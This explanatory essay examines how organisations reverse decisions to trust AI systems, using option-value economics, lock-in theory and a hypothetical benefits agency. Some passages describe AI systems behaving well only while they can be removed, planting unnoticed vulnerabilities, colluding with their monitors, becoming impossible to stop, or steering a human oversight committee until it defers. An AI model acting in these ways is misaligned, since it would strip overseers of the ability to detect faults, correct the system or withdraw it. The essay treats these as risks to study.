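# Reversing decisions to trust AI systems, and how lock-in makes it harder

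## What it means to reverse a decision to trust an AI system

An organisation, or a whole society, reverses a decision to trust an AI system when it stops relying on that system, either by switching to another one or by returning the work to people. The system may keep running for other customers. Reversals range from a firm cancelling its chatbot subscription to a government restoring human judgment to a welfare programme it had automated. Ideas for thinking about reversals come partly from the economics and politics of technology, and partly from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it.

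A *trust decision* is a choice to rely on an AI system in a way that lets it do harm if it fails or misbehaves. For example, a hospital might let a model rank patients by urgency, or a programmer might run code that a model wrote and nobody read. People usually treat these decisions as provisional and expect to go back to the old way if the system disappoints. Their ability to do so depends largely on things few of them monitor in the meantime, such as who still knows how to do the work.

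A hypothetical government agency pays disability support. For decades, its assessors have read applications, medical letters and bank statements to decide who qualifies and for how much. The agency then buys an AI system that reads these documents and proposes decisions. At first, an assessor checks every proposal. After a year, the system decides simple claims alone, and after three years it decides nearly all claims. By then, the agency has let most of its assessors go, and the housing department uses the system's results to set rents. Auditors then find that the system has been wrongly refusing people whose illness comes and goes. The minister tells parliament that the agency can reverse its decision to trust the system at any time.

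### Four senses of reversibility

The minister could mean that the agency has the legal right to stop, for example because the contract has a termination clause and no statute requires the agency to use the system. Or the minister could mean that the agency has the technical ability to switch the system off. That depends on whether someone at the agency has the credentials to cut the system's access to the claims database, and on whether copies of the system run elsewhere. The legal right and the technical ability are both worth having, and the agency might use both in a single afternoon.

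New claims would keep arriving after the agency switched the system off. To process them, it would need a *fallback*, meaning the people, skills, records and tools to do the task without the system. The agency now has forty assessors, down from nine hundred, and the newer ones have only ever reviewed the system's proposals, so switching it off would stop disability support. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong about putting AI systems in charge of very large decisions, argued that institutions in general can stay intact on paper after they have lost the competence to take back control.

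Undoing the harm to people the system has already wrongly refused is a separate task, and it would remain even if the agency had kept all nine hundred assessors. The agency can pay arrears with interest, but it cannot give a tenant back a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else. It will also struggle to find the claimants who gave up without appealing, because nothing in the files marks those refusals as mistakes.

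An agency can have a legal right to stop using an AI system and a working off switch, but still have no fallback or remedy. Another agency can have a fallback because it kept its whole staff, but be legally barred from using it because the legislature has ordered automated assessment.

In the philosophy of technology, Bergen's *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017) sets only two conditions for calling a technology reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and deployment in society, and they must be able to undo its undesirable material, institutional or symbolic outcomes. For the benefits agency, a material outcome would be unpaid rent, an institutional one would be a rulebook that officials rewrote to suit the system's categories, and a symbolic one would be a claimant's loss of standing among neighbours who now think she is a cheat.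 The first condition covers the legal right to stop and the off switch. In practice it also covers the fallback, since a country that closes its reactors has to get its electricity from somewhere else. The fallback is still worth listing separately, because an organisation with payments due on Friday needs another way to make them if it turns the system off.

Bergen also concluded that reversibility is a matter of degree and varies with the technology and its setting. One of his cases shows that planning for one sense of reversibility does not guarantee the others. Planners of geological disposal, which means burying high-level radioactive waste deep underground, have paid growing attention to whether later generations could retrieve the waste. In *Reversible Experiments*, Bergen tested geological disposal against both conditions and concluded that it still does not count as reversible, in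 part because stopping its further development would be difficult.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

What the agency has to take back depends on what it gave away. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft for discussion from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates two things that people tend to run together. A *trust handoff* puts AI systems in a position where they could seriously harm you if they chose to, and relies on them not to. A *decision handoff* lets AI systems make the decisions in fact, even if a person still formally approves them. (A trust decision is broader than a trust handoff, since it also covers a system that does damage by plain error.)

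Both can be small or large. In a small trust handoff, a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write most of a codebase. Anthropic's own security tests suggest that the model could plant vulnerabilities the programmer would never notice, but the programmer thinks it probably won't and keeps using it. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a large handoff. By September 2027, many thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 are running across its developer's data centres. Agent-4 surpasses people at coding and hacking, has helped secure its own network, advises the company's leaders, and is designing its successor. It appears loyal, but if it is not, the company cannot stop it, and quite possibly nobody else can either.

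In the small version of a decision handoff, the same programmer stops choosing file structures and interface logic. The programmer states a goal and presses a key to accept whatever the model suggests, unless a two-second read shows that it is absurd. In the large version, set in July 2028, an army of superintelligent systems must by design obey a human Oversight Committee. The systems negotiate and carry out a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Every time it objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and the committee came to agree.

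The committee could still say no, but Kokotajlo compares it to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. This makes a decision handoff easy to overlook in an organisation chart. The benefits agency may require an assessor to sign every refusal, but if the assessors sign whatever they see, the system is making the decisions.

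Either handoff can occur without the other. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems have the means to take over from about September 2027, but for several months afterwards executives and politicians still argue and issue orders, and the systems obey. Trust has been handed over, but decisions have not yet been. At the agency, the equivalent would be a system that only drafts letters but has write access to the payments database. In the opposite case, AI systems would make all the important decisions, but under controls so tight that they could not seize power if they tried. Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine at the scale of a civilisation, and treats decision handoff as the more intense step, usually the later one. On a small scale it is ordinary. The agency could let the system settle every claim below a low weekly sum, cap the total, and have a separate team recheck a sample. The system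 would then decide many cases but could not do much damage.

Handing off trust to an AI system and handing off decisions to it go wrong in different ways, and this affects whether they can be reversed. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. An untrustworthy executive may lie, push rivals off the board, and eventually become impossible to dismiss, so the board loses the power to reverse its choice. A trustworthy executive would leave when told to, but may hold different values and take the charity somewhere the board never meant to go. The board could still reverse that choice, but it might notice the problem too late to have much left to restore. Kokotajlo expects those in charge of powerful AI to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a person in the loop long after that person has stopped being useful. If he is right, the public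 will tend to still see a person in the loop after the power to reverse the choice is gone.

The post concedes that both handoffs are matters of degree and says it treats them as binaries only for ease of communication. Onni, a commenter, thought this concession did not go far enough. Onni pointed out that Kokotajlo had suggested humanity might avoid trust handoff altogether through some scheme in which AI systems watch one another, but had then listed a very similar scheme at the mild end of trust handoff. Onni added that employees could wreck almost any company if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed off trust to the staff. Without an agreed threshold for what counts as a handoff, no prediction that one will happen by some date can turn out wrong. Onni also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust.

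The reply conceded a good deal. It welcomed the comparison with employees, admitted some dissatisfaction with the proposed terms and asked for better ones. It held that the concepts are falsifiable, though it would be nice if they were easier to measure. Onni suggested asking how much oversight exists, how carefully people have designed the checks, and how far power sits with a single AI system rather than several competing ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise describes a spectrum from treating an AI system as a likely schemer to deferring to it on everything, and allows that people may defer on some tasks and keep others for themselves.

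The reply did not address the point that nobody consciously decides, which is the more serious part of the objection when it comes to reversal. The agency in the example never met to discuss whether to hand over disability support. It expanded the list of simple claims a few times and left some posts unfilled, so there was no occasion when somebody would have asked for an exit plan. The remedy is probably to track quantities that change gradually, such as the share of proposals that assessors overturn, the number of databases the system can write to, and the number of staff who could assess a claim from scratch.

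### Replacement and withdrawal

"Going back" can also mean either *replacement*, which is swapping one AI system or supplier for another, or *withdrawal*, which is returning the task to people or to older methods. The *exit cost* is everything that an organisation loses or spends in ending its reliance by either route.

The two routes require different preparations. To replace its system, the agency needs a rival supplier, claims data in a format the rival can read, and a few months of running both systems side by side, but hardly any assessors. To withdraw, it needs hundreds of assessors, and a rival supplier doesn't help. An organisation can therefore learn to switch models easily every year while losing all ability to withdraw. Its managers may sincerely report that they don't depend on any particular supplier, but they still depend on having one.

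The right route depends on the fault. If the system refuses people with fluctuating illnesses because of how one company trained it, a competitor's product may fix the problem. If every available model makes the same mistake, or a court rules that a person must weigh such claims, only withdrawal will work. The same holds for trust handoff. Kokotajlo notes that one can hand trust to a particular copy of a particular model or to AI systems collectively. In the collective case, models from different companies monitor one another, and the danger is that they all collude. Replacing one of those models leaves the collective arrangement in place.

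Delegation is not in itself permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how people might permanently lose influence over their own future, and they say that delegation alone does not amount to such a loss. People may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with the conditions under which these mechanisms no longer offer a realistic way to reverse the delegation.

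### Path dependence and lock-in

*Path dependence* means that earlier choices affect which later choices are available or practical. Suppose the agency redesigned its application form around the fields that the system reads, and dropped the page on which claimants used to describe an ordinary day. Assessors who return to the work will find three years of files without the page they relied on most. Human assessment is still allowed, but the change to the form has made it slower and worse.

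*Lock-in* is strong path dependence, in which leaving the present arrangement has become very costly or very unlikely. Scholars disagree about which of these the definition should rest on. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rejected that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a person could keep institutions stable for millions of years. They rejected it because whether something is impossible to change depends on who is trying to change it and what options they have. That is often hard to determine, especially when the world contains entities built to dislike the change.

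Their own definition is based on uncertainty rather than ability. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep more than a trivial probability. When they judge how likely something is to last, they mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course. Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. The departure of independent groups into space in different directions would also be one if it made global coordination permanently impossible.

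The definition of lock-in as a fall in uncertainty also applies to a single agency, over a shorter period. Before the agency closes its training school for assessors, a well-informed observer might give even odds that people will be deciding disability claims in ten years. Afterwards, the observer might put the chance at one in twenty. Under this definition, the closure locks the agency in because it makes the outcome much less uncertain. A definition that required that nobody be able to change course would not count this as lock-in, since the director has the same powers as before.

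Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their test does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. The forecast would be the same for an agency that kept its AI system after ten years of honest trials and for one that kept it because it had lost the means to do anything else.

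In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no way out, yet in some of the cases that worry him most, those in power could change their views and alter society but won't. Defining lock-in as any state that persists does not help much either, because a loose version of that test includes too much and a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Since there is no sharp line between lock-in and other strong effects of early choices, he prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. It applies to an effect that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good one expects the future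 to be.

No benefits agency will meet the condition about civilisation's lifetime. But MacAskill's complaint about the word "lock-in" still applies, because the most common kind of lock-in at work is probably one where an organisation could leave a system but never will.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why early choices are hard to make carefully, even though they weigh so heavily. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know the effects, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the problems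 with leaded petrol. Today the harms are clear, but much of modern life depends on the car.

The later difficulty comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. The benefits agency has both problems, because the housing department sets rents from the agency's results and the agency has become its supplier's largest customer.

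Collingridge thought better forecasting was a dead end. Influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people choose new technologies in ignorance, without even a list of the possible outcomes, and that they should therefore choose what they can correct. As Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets it out, a decision is easy to correct, or "corrigible", when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling draw out the companion criteria:

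- *Controllability.* The control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, should be low. Where nobody knows it in advance, options with low fixed costs are safer, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.
- *Flexibility.* A choice should keep other options open. Many small units do this better than a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. (Economists put a price on such openness and call it option value.)
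- *Insensitivity to error.* People should be able to find and fix a mistake in a short time, and having made it should leave them little worse off than the correct choice would have.

The agency's purchase does surprisingly well on some of these criteria. It rents the system by the month, so its fixed costs are low and it can cancel. It does badly on discovering mistakes, because a claimant who never appeals leaves no sign that anything went wrong. Applying the rule about fixed costs to the new system also leaves out the heavy investment, which was in the old assessment service. That service took decades to build, and the agency scrapped it to save money. A buyer who looked only at the price of the new system would have rated the decision as highly correctable.

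One criticism of the dilemma is that it doesn't fit the historical record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have cut pollution and made flying very safe over several decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that control always comes too early or too late. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke from combustion, and in those cases regulators can act before they understand the machine. The article accepts that the tension is real, and finds it worst where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI largely fits that last description.

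Croy's criticism goes deeper because it concerns the remedy. Collingridge himself said that keeping a decision correctable costs money. No developer can spend everything on finding and fixing errors, so somebody has to decide how much to spend, which requires estimating how frequent and severe the errors will be. Collingridge had declared such estimates impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replied that nobody builds a system for the sake of flexibility, and that only a prediction about the world can show whether flexibility is worth the money. He also doubted the advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some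 options and opens others, and what matters is whether the desirable ones remain available.

Croy still saw a place for correctability. He argued that people learn about a technology gradually, and that few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast. In his view, while people know little, they should pursue a range of alternatives and make sure that some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can work out where correctability is worth the sacrifices it requires.

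The benefits agency knows from decades of appeals how often assessors wrongly refuse a claim and what each wrong refusal costs to correct, so it can work out how many assessors are worth keeping on the payroll for errors of that kind. Those appeals are little guide to faults that no human assessor ever had, so whatever the agency sets aside for them will be partly a guess.

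## The value of an exit, and how it shrinks as leaving gets dearer

Since the 1970s, economists have had a method for Croy's problem of how much to spend on keeping a decision correctable. They calculate *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that people can change after learning more. The same calculation gives the value of being able to leave an AI system, and the exit cost at which that value falls to zero.

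### Option value

The method began with a problem about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) sets out the problem in two periods. In each period, somebody decides whether to develop a tract or preserve it, and development is permanent. In the first period, nobody knows what development will be worth in the second, but they will know by the time the second begins.

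Suppose that developing in the second period will turn out to be worth either 30 more than preserving or 60 less, with even odds. A conventional analyst takes the average, minus 15, concludes that nobody should develop in the second period either, and enters zero. An owner who waits for the news will develop in the good case and preserve in the bad one, which is worth 15 on average. The analyst has missed that 15, which is the option value of leaving the land alone in the first period. (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to keep it apart from an older idea with the same name.) In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the formula amounts to this, where E means the average over possible outcomes:

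option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The first term is the value of choosing after learning more, and the second is the value of choosing based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore the new information.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year while studying a plan to run a ring road through public forests around Paris. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) shows that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. An irreversible step can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as lowering a project's benefits, which one then weighs against its costs as usual.

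Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed. Dixit and Pindyck's standard case is a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose it costs 1,000 to build, widgets sell for 100 now, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in expected revenue worth 1,100, a gain of 100 after the cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about 295. Building today passes the usual test because the expected gain is positive, but it is still a mistake because waiting is worth more. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable assumptions it may pay to wait until benefits are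 about twice the cost.

Fisher showed that the land problem and the factory problem are the same. Postponing a decision is valuable only if the person making it will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Some evidence suggests that investors behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines and found a good fit in both size and timing. But a mine owner can check the price of copper every day, whereas the reliability of a claims system has no market price.

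### What an exit is worth at different prices

In the land problem, nobody can reverse the decision. A benefits agency can usually reverse its decision if it pays enough, so the exit cost can range from zero to prohibitive.

Suppose the agency adopts its AI system for two periods. All figures are relative to keeping human assessors, and they include harm to claimants as well as money. The system yields 10 in the first period. The agency then learns whether the system is sound or unsound, which are equally likely. The second period is worth 30 if the system is sound and minus 60 if it is unsound. If it is unsound, the agency can leave and incur the exit cost, or stay and take the loss.

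If exit is free, adoption is worth 10 plus half of 30, which is 25. If exit costs 20, the agency has an even chance of paying that, so adoption is worth 15. If exit costs 60 or more, leaving costs at least as much as staying, so the agency keeps a system it knows to be unsound.

| Exit cost | What the agency does if the system is unsound | Worth of adopting | Part of that worth due to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
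| 0 | Leaves | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | Leaves | 15 | 20 |
| 50 | Leaves | 0 | 5 |
| 60 or more | Stays | −5 | 0 |

In general, if *b* is the first-period benefit, *p* the chance that the system is sound, *G* the later gain if it is, *L* the later loss if it isn't, and *c* the exit cost, then

worth of adopting = *b* + *pG* − (1 − *p*) × min(*c*, *L*)

where min(*c*, *L*) means whichever is smaller. The exit adds (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *c*) while *c* is below *L*, and nothing after that.

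The agency pays the exit cost only in the bad case, so its accounts don't show a rise in that cost while things go well. Even if the exit cost rose from 0 to 60 during the first period, the annual report would still show a gain of 10.

It also matters who bears the loss *L*. Officials bear much of the exit cost, in budget and embarrassment, while claimants bear most of the harm from an unsound system. If officials count only 20 of the total loss of 60, they will keep an unsound system whenever leaving costs more than 20. Suppose leaving costs 25. Adoption would be worth 12.5 to everyone taken together if officials were willing to leave an unsound system, but it is worth minus 5 because they aren't.

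### Faults that nobody notices

So far the agency always finds out in time. Suppose instead that it recognises an unsound system only with probability *q*, and otherwise carries on and takes the full loss:

worth of adopting = *b* + *pG* − (1 − *p*) × [*q* × min(*c*, *L*) + (1 − *q*) × *L*]

With an exit cost of 20 and *q* at one half, adoption is worth 5, down from 15. With *q* at one quarter it is worth nothing. With *q* at zero it is worth minus 5, exactly as if there were no exit. (The formula leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that the agency does better to keep a system that has raised no alarm than to pay to leave it. That holds in each of these cases.)

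A cheap exit and good detection each make the other more valuable. When *q*, the chance of detection, is one half, cutting the exit cost from 20 to zero raises the value of adopting from 5 to 10. Raising *q* to one while the exit cost stays at 20 raises that value to 15. An agency in this position should probably spend its next pound on auditors rather than on easier contract terms. Once leaving costs 60, better auditors add nothing to the value of adopting, because the agency would stay whatever they found.

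An uneventful period is some evidence that a system is sound, but how much depends on detection. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, has a planner update beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If μ is the initial chance that the technology is harmful and *q* the chance that harm would have come to light by now, then after a quiet period the chance of harm is

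μ(1 − *q*) / [μ(1 − *q*) + (1 − μ)]

If the chance of harm starts at one half and *q* is also one half, a quiet period lowers that chance to one third. If *q* is zero, the chance stays at one half no matter how many quiet periods pass.

This is a serious difficulty with AI systems whose faults may show only once they hold real power. In the innocent version, a system that only drafts letters has no occasion to mishandle payments, so a year of good letters is little guide to what it will do with the payments database. In the worse version, a system with aims of its own behaves well for as long as people can remove it. The chance of detecting the fault is then close to zero while leaving is easy, and detection becomes easy only after leaving has become too hard for anyone to choose it. Adoption is worth minus 5 in that case, even if the adopter could have left without any loss on the first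 day. The developer of Agent-4, in Kokotajlo's large trust handoff, is in this position.

### The race between learning and lock-in

Exit costs usually change over time, for reasons the next three sections discuss. If they rise while the agency is still learning about the system, then when it finds a fault matters as much as whether it finds one.

In this example, leaving costs 10 after one year, 20 after two, and so on, so after six years nobody would pay to leave. An unsound system's fault has the same chance of coming to light each year. The earlier figures of 10 and the possible 30 or minus 60 now cover the whole period of use, and the other figures are unchanged. The calculation leaves out harm done before the fault is discovered, which makes adoption look better than it is. The last column shows the results if the exit cost rises twice as fast.

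| Yearly chance of discovering the fault | Worth of adopting if the exit cost rises by 10 a year | Worth of adopting if it rises by 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.2 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.6 | −2.1 |
| 5% | −1.5 | −3.5 |

At a yearly chance of 10%, the agency has about a 41% chance of finding the fault in the first five years, while leaving still costs less than staying. If faults can surface at any moment at a rate λ, and the exit cost rises steadily at a rate *g*, the average bill for an unsound system is

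(*g*/λ) × (1 − e^(−λ*L*/*g*))

Only the ratio of *g* to λ matters here. An organisation that delegates twice as fast can keep the same safety margin if it also finds mistakes twice as fast. Slowing the rise in exit costs has the same effect as finding mistakes faster.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a race of this kind across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have harmful uses in many sectors. If that happens, each sector already using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. A planner should adopt the technology in a sector once the present gain exceeds the product of the estimated chance that a disaster is coming,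 the rate at which it would arrive, the chance of getting stuck, and the long-run loss from being stuck. If no sector could get stuck, this product would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

In the paper's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their gross output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage where people are stuck with it, and a short delay loses little of the benefit when so much of it lies far in the future.

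Those dates depend on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, and they stress how uncertain all such inputs are. The product of four terms is more useful than the dates. Because the terms multiply, halving the chance of getting stuck strengthens the case for adoption as much as halving the chance of the disaster does.

### Hysteresis

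An agency that already has an AI system can be right to keep it on the same evidence that should stop another agency from adopting it. Suppose the second period is about to begin and, given the evidence, the chance that the system is sound is *r*. Using the system for that period is then worth 30*r* − 60(1 − *r*) on average. An agency without the system should adopt it only if *r* is above two thirds. An agency that already has it and would have to pay 20 to leave should keep it unless *r* is below four ninths, or about 44%. If leaving costs 50, the agency should keep it unless *r* is below about 11%.

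So an agency that adopted at 80% confidence and has since dropped to 50% will stay, though nobody would adopt at 50%. Economists call this *hysteresis*, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause, as when iron stays magnetic after the magnet is gone. Dixit built the standard model of it in 1989, for firms that enter and leave a market as prices move. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) describes how firms hold back until the price is well above their long-run average cost. Once in, they put up with long periods of operating losses and may stay even when the price is well below their running costs.

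Uncertainty widens the gap because a firm that closes must pay again to reopen if the price recovers, which gives staying open an option value. The agency is in the same position if it rehires hundreds of assessors and the supplier fixes the fault six months later. Option value is a reason to delay adopting a system and, after adoption, a reason to delay abandoning it.

This behaviour can be rational, but it makes ten years of uninterrupted use poor evidence that a system works, because the agency would have kept a fairly bad one too. A warning that would have stopped the purchase of a system may also be far too weak to persuade the agency to abandon it once it is in use. An agency that wants to act on such warnings later has to keep its exit cost low, or decide in advance what evidence will make it leave.

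### When waiting is the wrong choice

If the truth about the system will come out in a year whatever the agency does, the agency can wait for it. It gives up the first-period 10, adopts only if the system is sound, and never pays to leave. Waiting is then worth half of 30, or 15. Adopting now is better only if

*b* > (1 − *p*) × min(*c*, *L*)

which here means an exit cost below 20. The 30 doesn't appear in the comparison, since the agency collects it either way. What decides the matter is the benefit lost by waiting, set against the damage that waiting avoids. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule: make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

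The 10 lost by waiting doesn't come back, though people who argue for waiting sometimes treat it as the choice that keeps everything open. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If the system would have cut the queue for disability support, some claimants will have died while waiting for a decision. The agency may also lose the chance to adopt later. With an exit cost of 30, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 15, but if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the agency couldn't adopt later, it should adopt now.

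Delay also has no quasi-option value unless it offers a chance to gather new information, according to an OECD chapter on the subject. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* allows one other reason to delay, which is that the action itself may become more worthwhile later. This could happen with AI, because the systems keep improving. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models when faster progress favours waiting. Leaving aside what a firm learns by running the system, it does so when the chance of adopting later is greater than the share of future improvement that a system installed today could absorb. Expected progress therefore gives a firm good reason to wait if it would have to rebuild its procedures for each new model, but little reason if it can swap in new models as they appear.

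The argument for waiting is weakest where the lessons come only from deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society learns at the same pace however many sectors adopt. Gans instead assumed that wider adoption makes harm more likely to be discovered, and found that when adoption is reversible, the need to learn favours adopting sooner. Even a planner who expects to lose at first may adopt. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 10 a period and an even chance of damage of 25 a period, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. The first period loses 2.5 on average, but the chance to continue only if no harm appears is worth 4.5. Gans also found that when adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious but can lead a pessimistic one to adopt a little instead of nothing.

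If the benefits agency can discover the fault only by using the system, waiting is worth zero. At exit costs below 20, the agency should adopt now, whether or not discovery requires use. Between 20 and 50, it should adopt if discovery requires use and wait if the truth will emerge anyway. Above 50, it should hold off in both cases.

Fisher and Hanemann suspected that people overstate how often the lessons depend on deployment, though this is an empirical question. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses without clearing it. The agency could run the system on ten thousand old claims and discover the error about fluctuating illnesses without refusing anybody. But it couldn't learn from old files whether refused claimants would give up appealing, or whether doctors would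 start writing their letters to suit the system. Gans makes the same point about laboratory tests, which can detect direct effects but not how people change their behaviour in response.

A pilot may settle whether to adopt the system. Suppose the agency hands over a tenth of its claims, and this is enough to reveal any fault. Even if leaving full adoption would cost 60, leaving the pilot costs only 6, and the pilot is worth 13, compared with minus 5 for full adoption. But Fisher and Hanemann stress that much depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. In Gans's model, the chance of spotting a fault equals the share of claims handed over, so a clean pilot on a tenth of claims lowers the chance that the system is unsound only from 50% to about 47%. The agency should expand only if that chance is below a third, so it would have to hand over more than half its claims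 before a clean record justified handing over the rest. And if a system behaves well until it holds real power, no pilot that withholds that power will reveal the fault. The agency would then learn little from either waiting or deploying, and delay would be worthwhile only if somebody used the time for research that would expose the fault beforehand.

Past experience gives some support to the objection that rivals won't wait. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, Acemoglu among them, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No discernible pause followed, as Gans wrote the next year in Business & Finance. A benefits agency has a reason to wait when other countries adopt first, because it can read their audit reports for free. A firm that waits, however, may lose its customers. When leaving costs 60, adopting is worth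 minus 5 and waiting is worth 15. A firm that would lose more than 20 to its competitors by waiting will therefore adopt a system on which it expects to lose.

Competitors would gain much of what that firm would lose, so the objection is stronger for the firm than for society. Acemoglu and Lensman found that firms which bear only part of the damage adopt too early, even when each acts sensibly in its own interest. The objection holds where a rival's lead would be permanent and waiting would not reduce the danger. If a competitor's system would do everyone the same harm anyway, a firm that waits gives up the benefit and still suffers the harm. The objection fails where a regulator or an agreement can make all the rivals wait together, because then nobody falls behind.

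## How deeper delegation removes the ability to take work back

Delegation like the benefits agency's deepens in steps. The system performs well, so people check it less and give it more to do. Approval becomes a habit, and staff leave or lose practice, until hardly anyone can judge the system's work or do it themselves. Good measurements show that people relax their checks, but studies conflict on whether experts lose skill, and very little research covers whether organisations still train new experts.

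### How a good record relaxes the checking

The best field data come from programmers who use AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as editing files or running code. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of unattended runs also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, so growing trust probably explains part of it.

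Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks this is because people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, which may well be better supervision. But only about a third of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context. Many others happened because the tool was too slow or the user wanted to do the next step personally. People who reach 750 sessions were also probably more enthusiastic from the start than those who gave up after ten.

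Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Mistakes in the most complex tasks would also be the hardest for a reviewer to spot.

Relaxing the checks can be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people also need checks to find out whether a system needs less checking. An agency that reviews fewer claims will find fewer mistakes, and its record will then seem to justify reviewing even fewer. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *q*, the chance of detecting a fault, so the clean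 record grows longer but becomes weaker evidence that the system is reliable.

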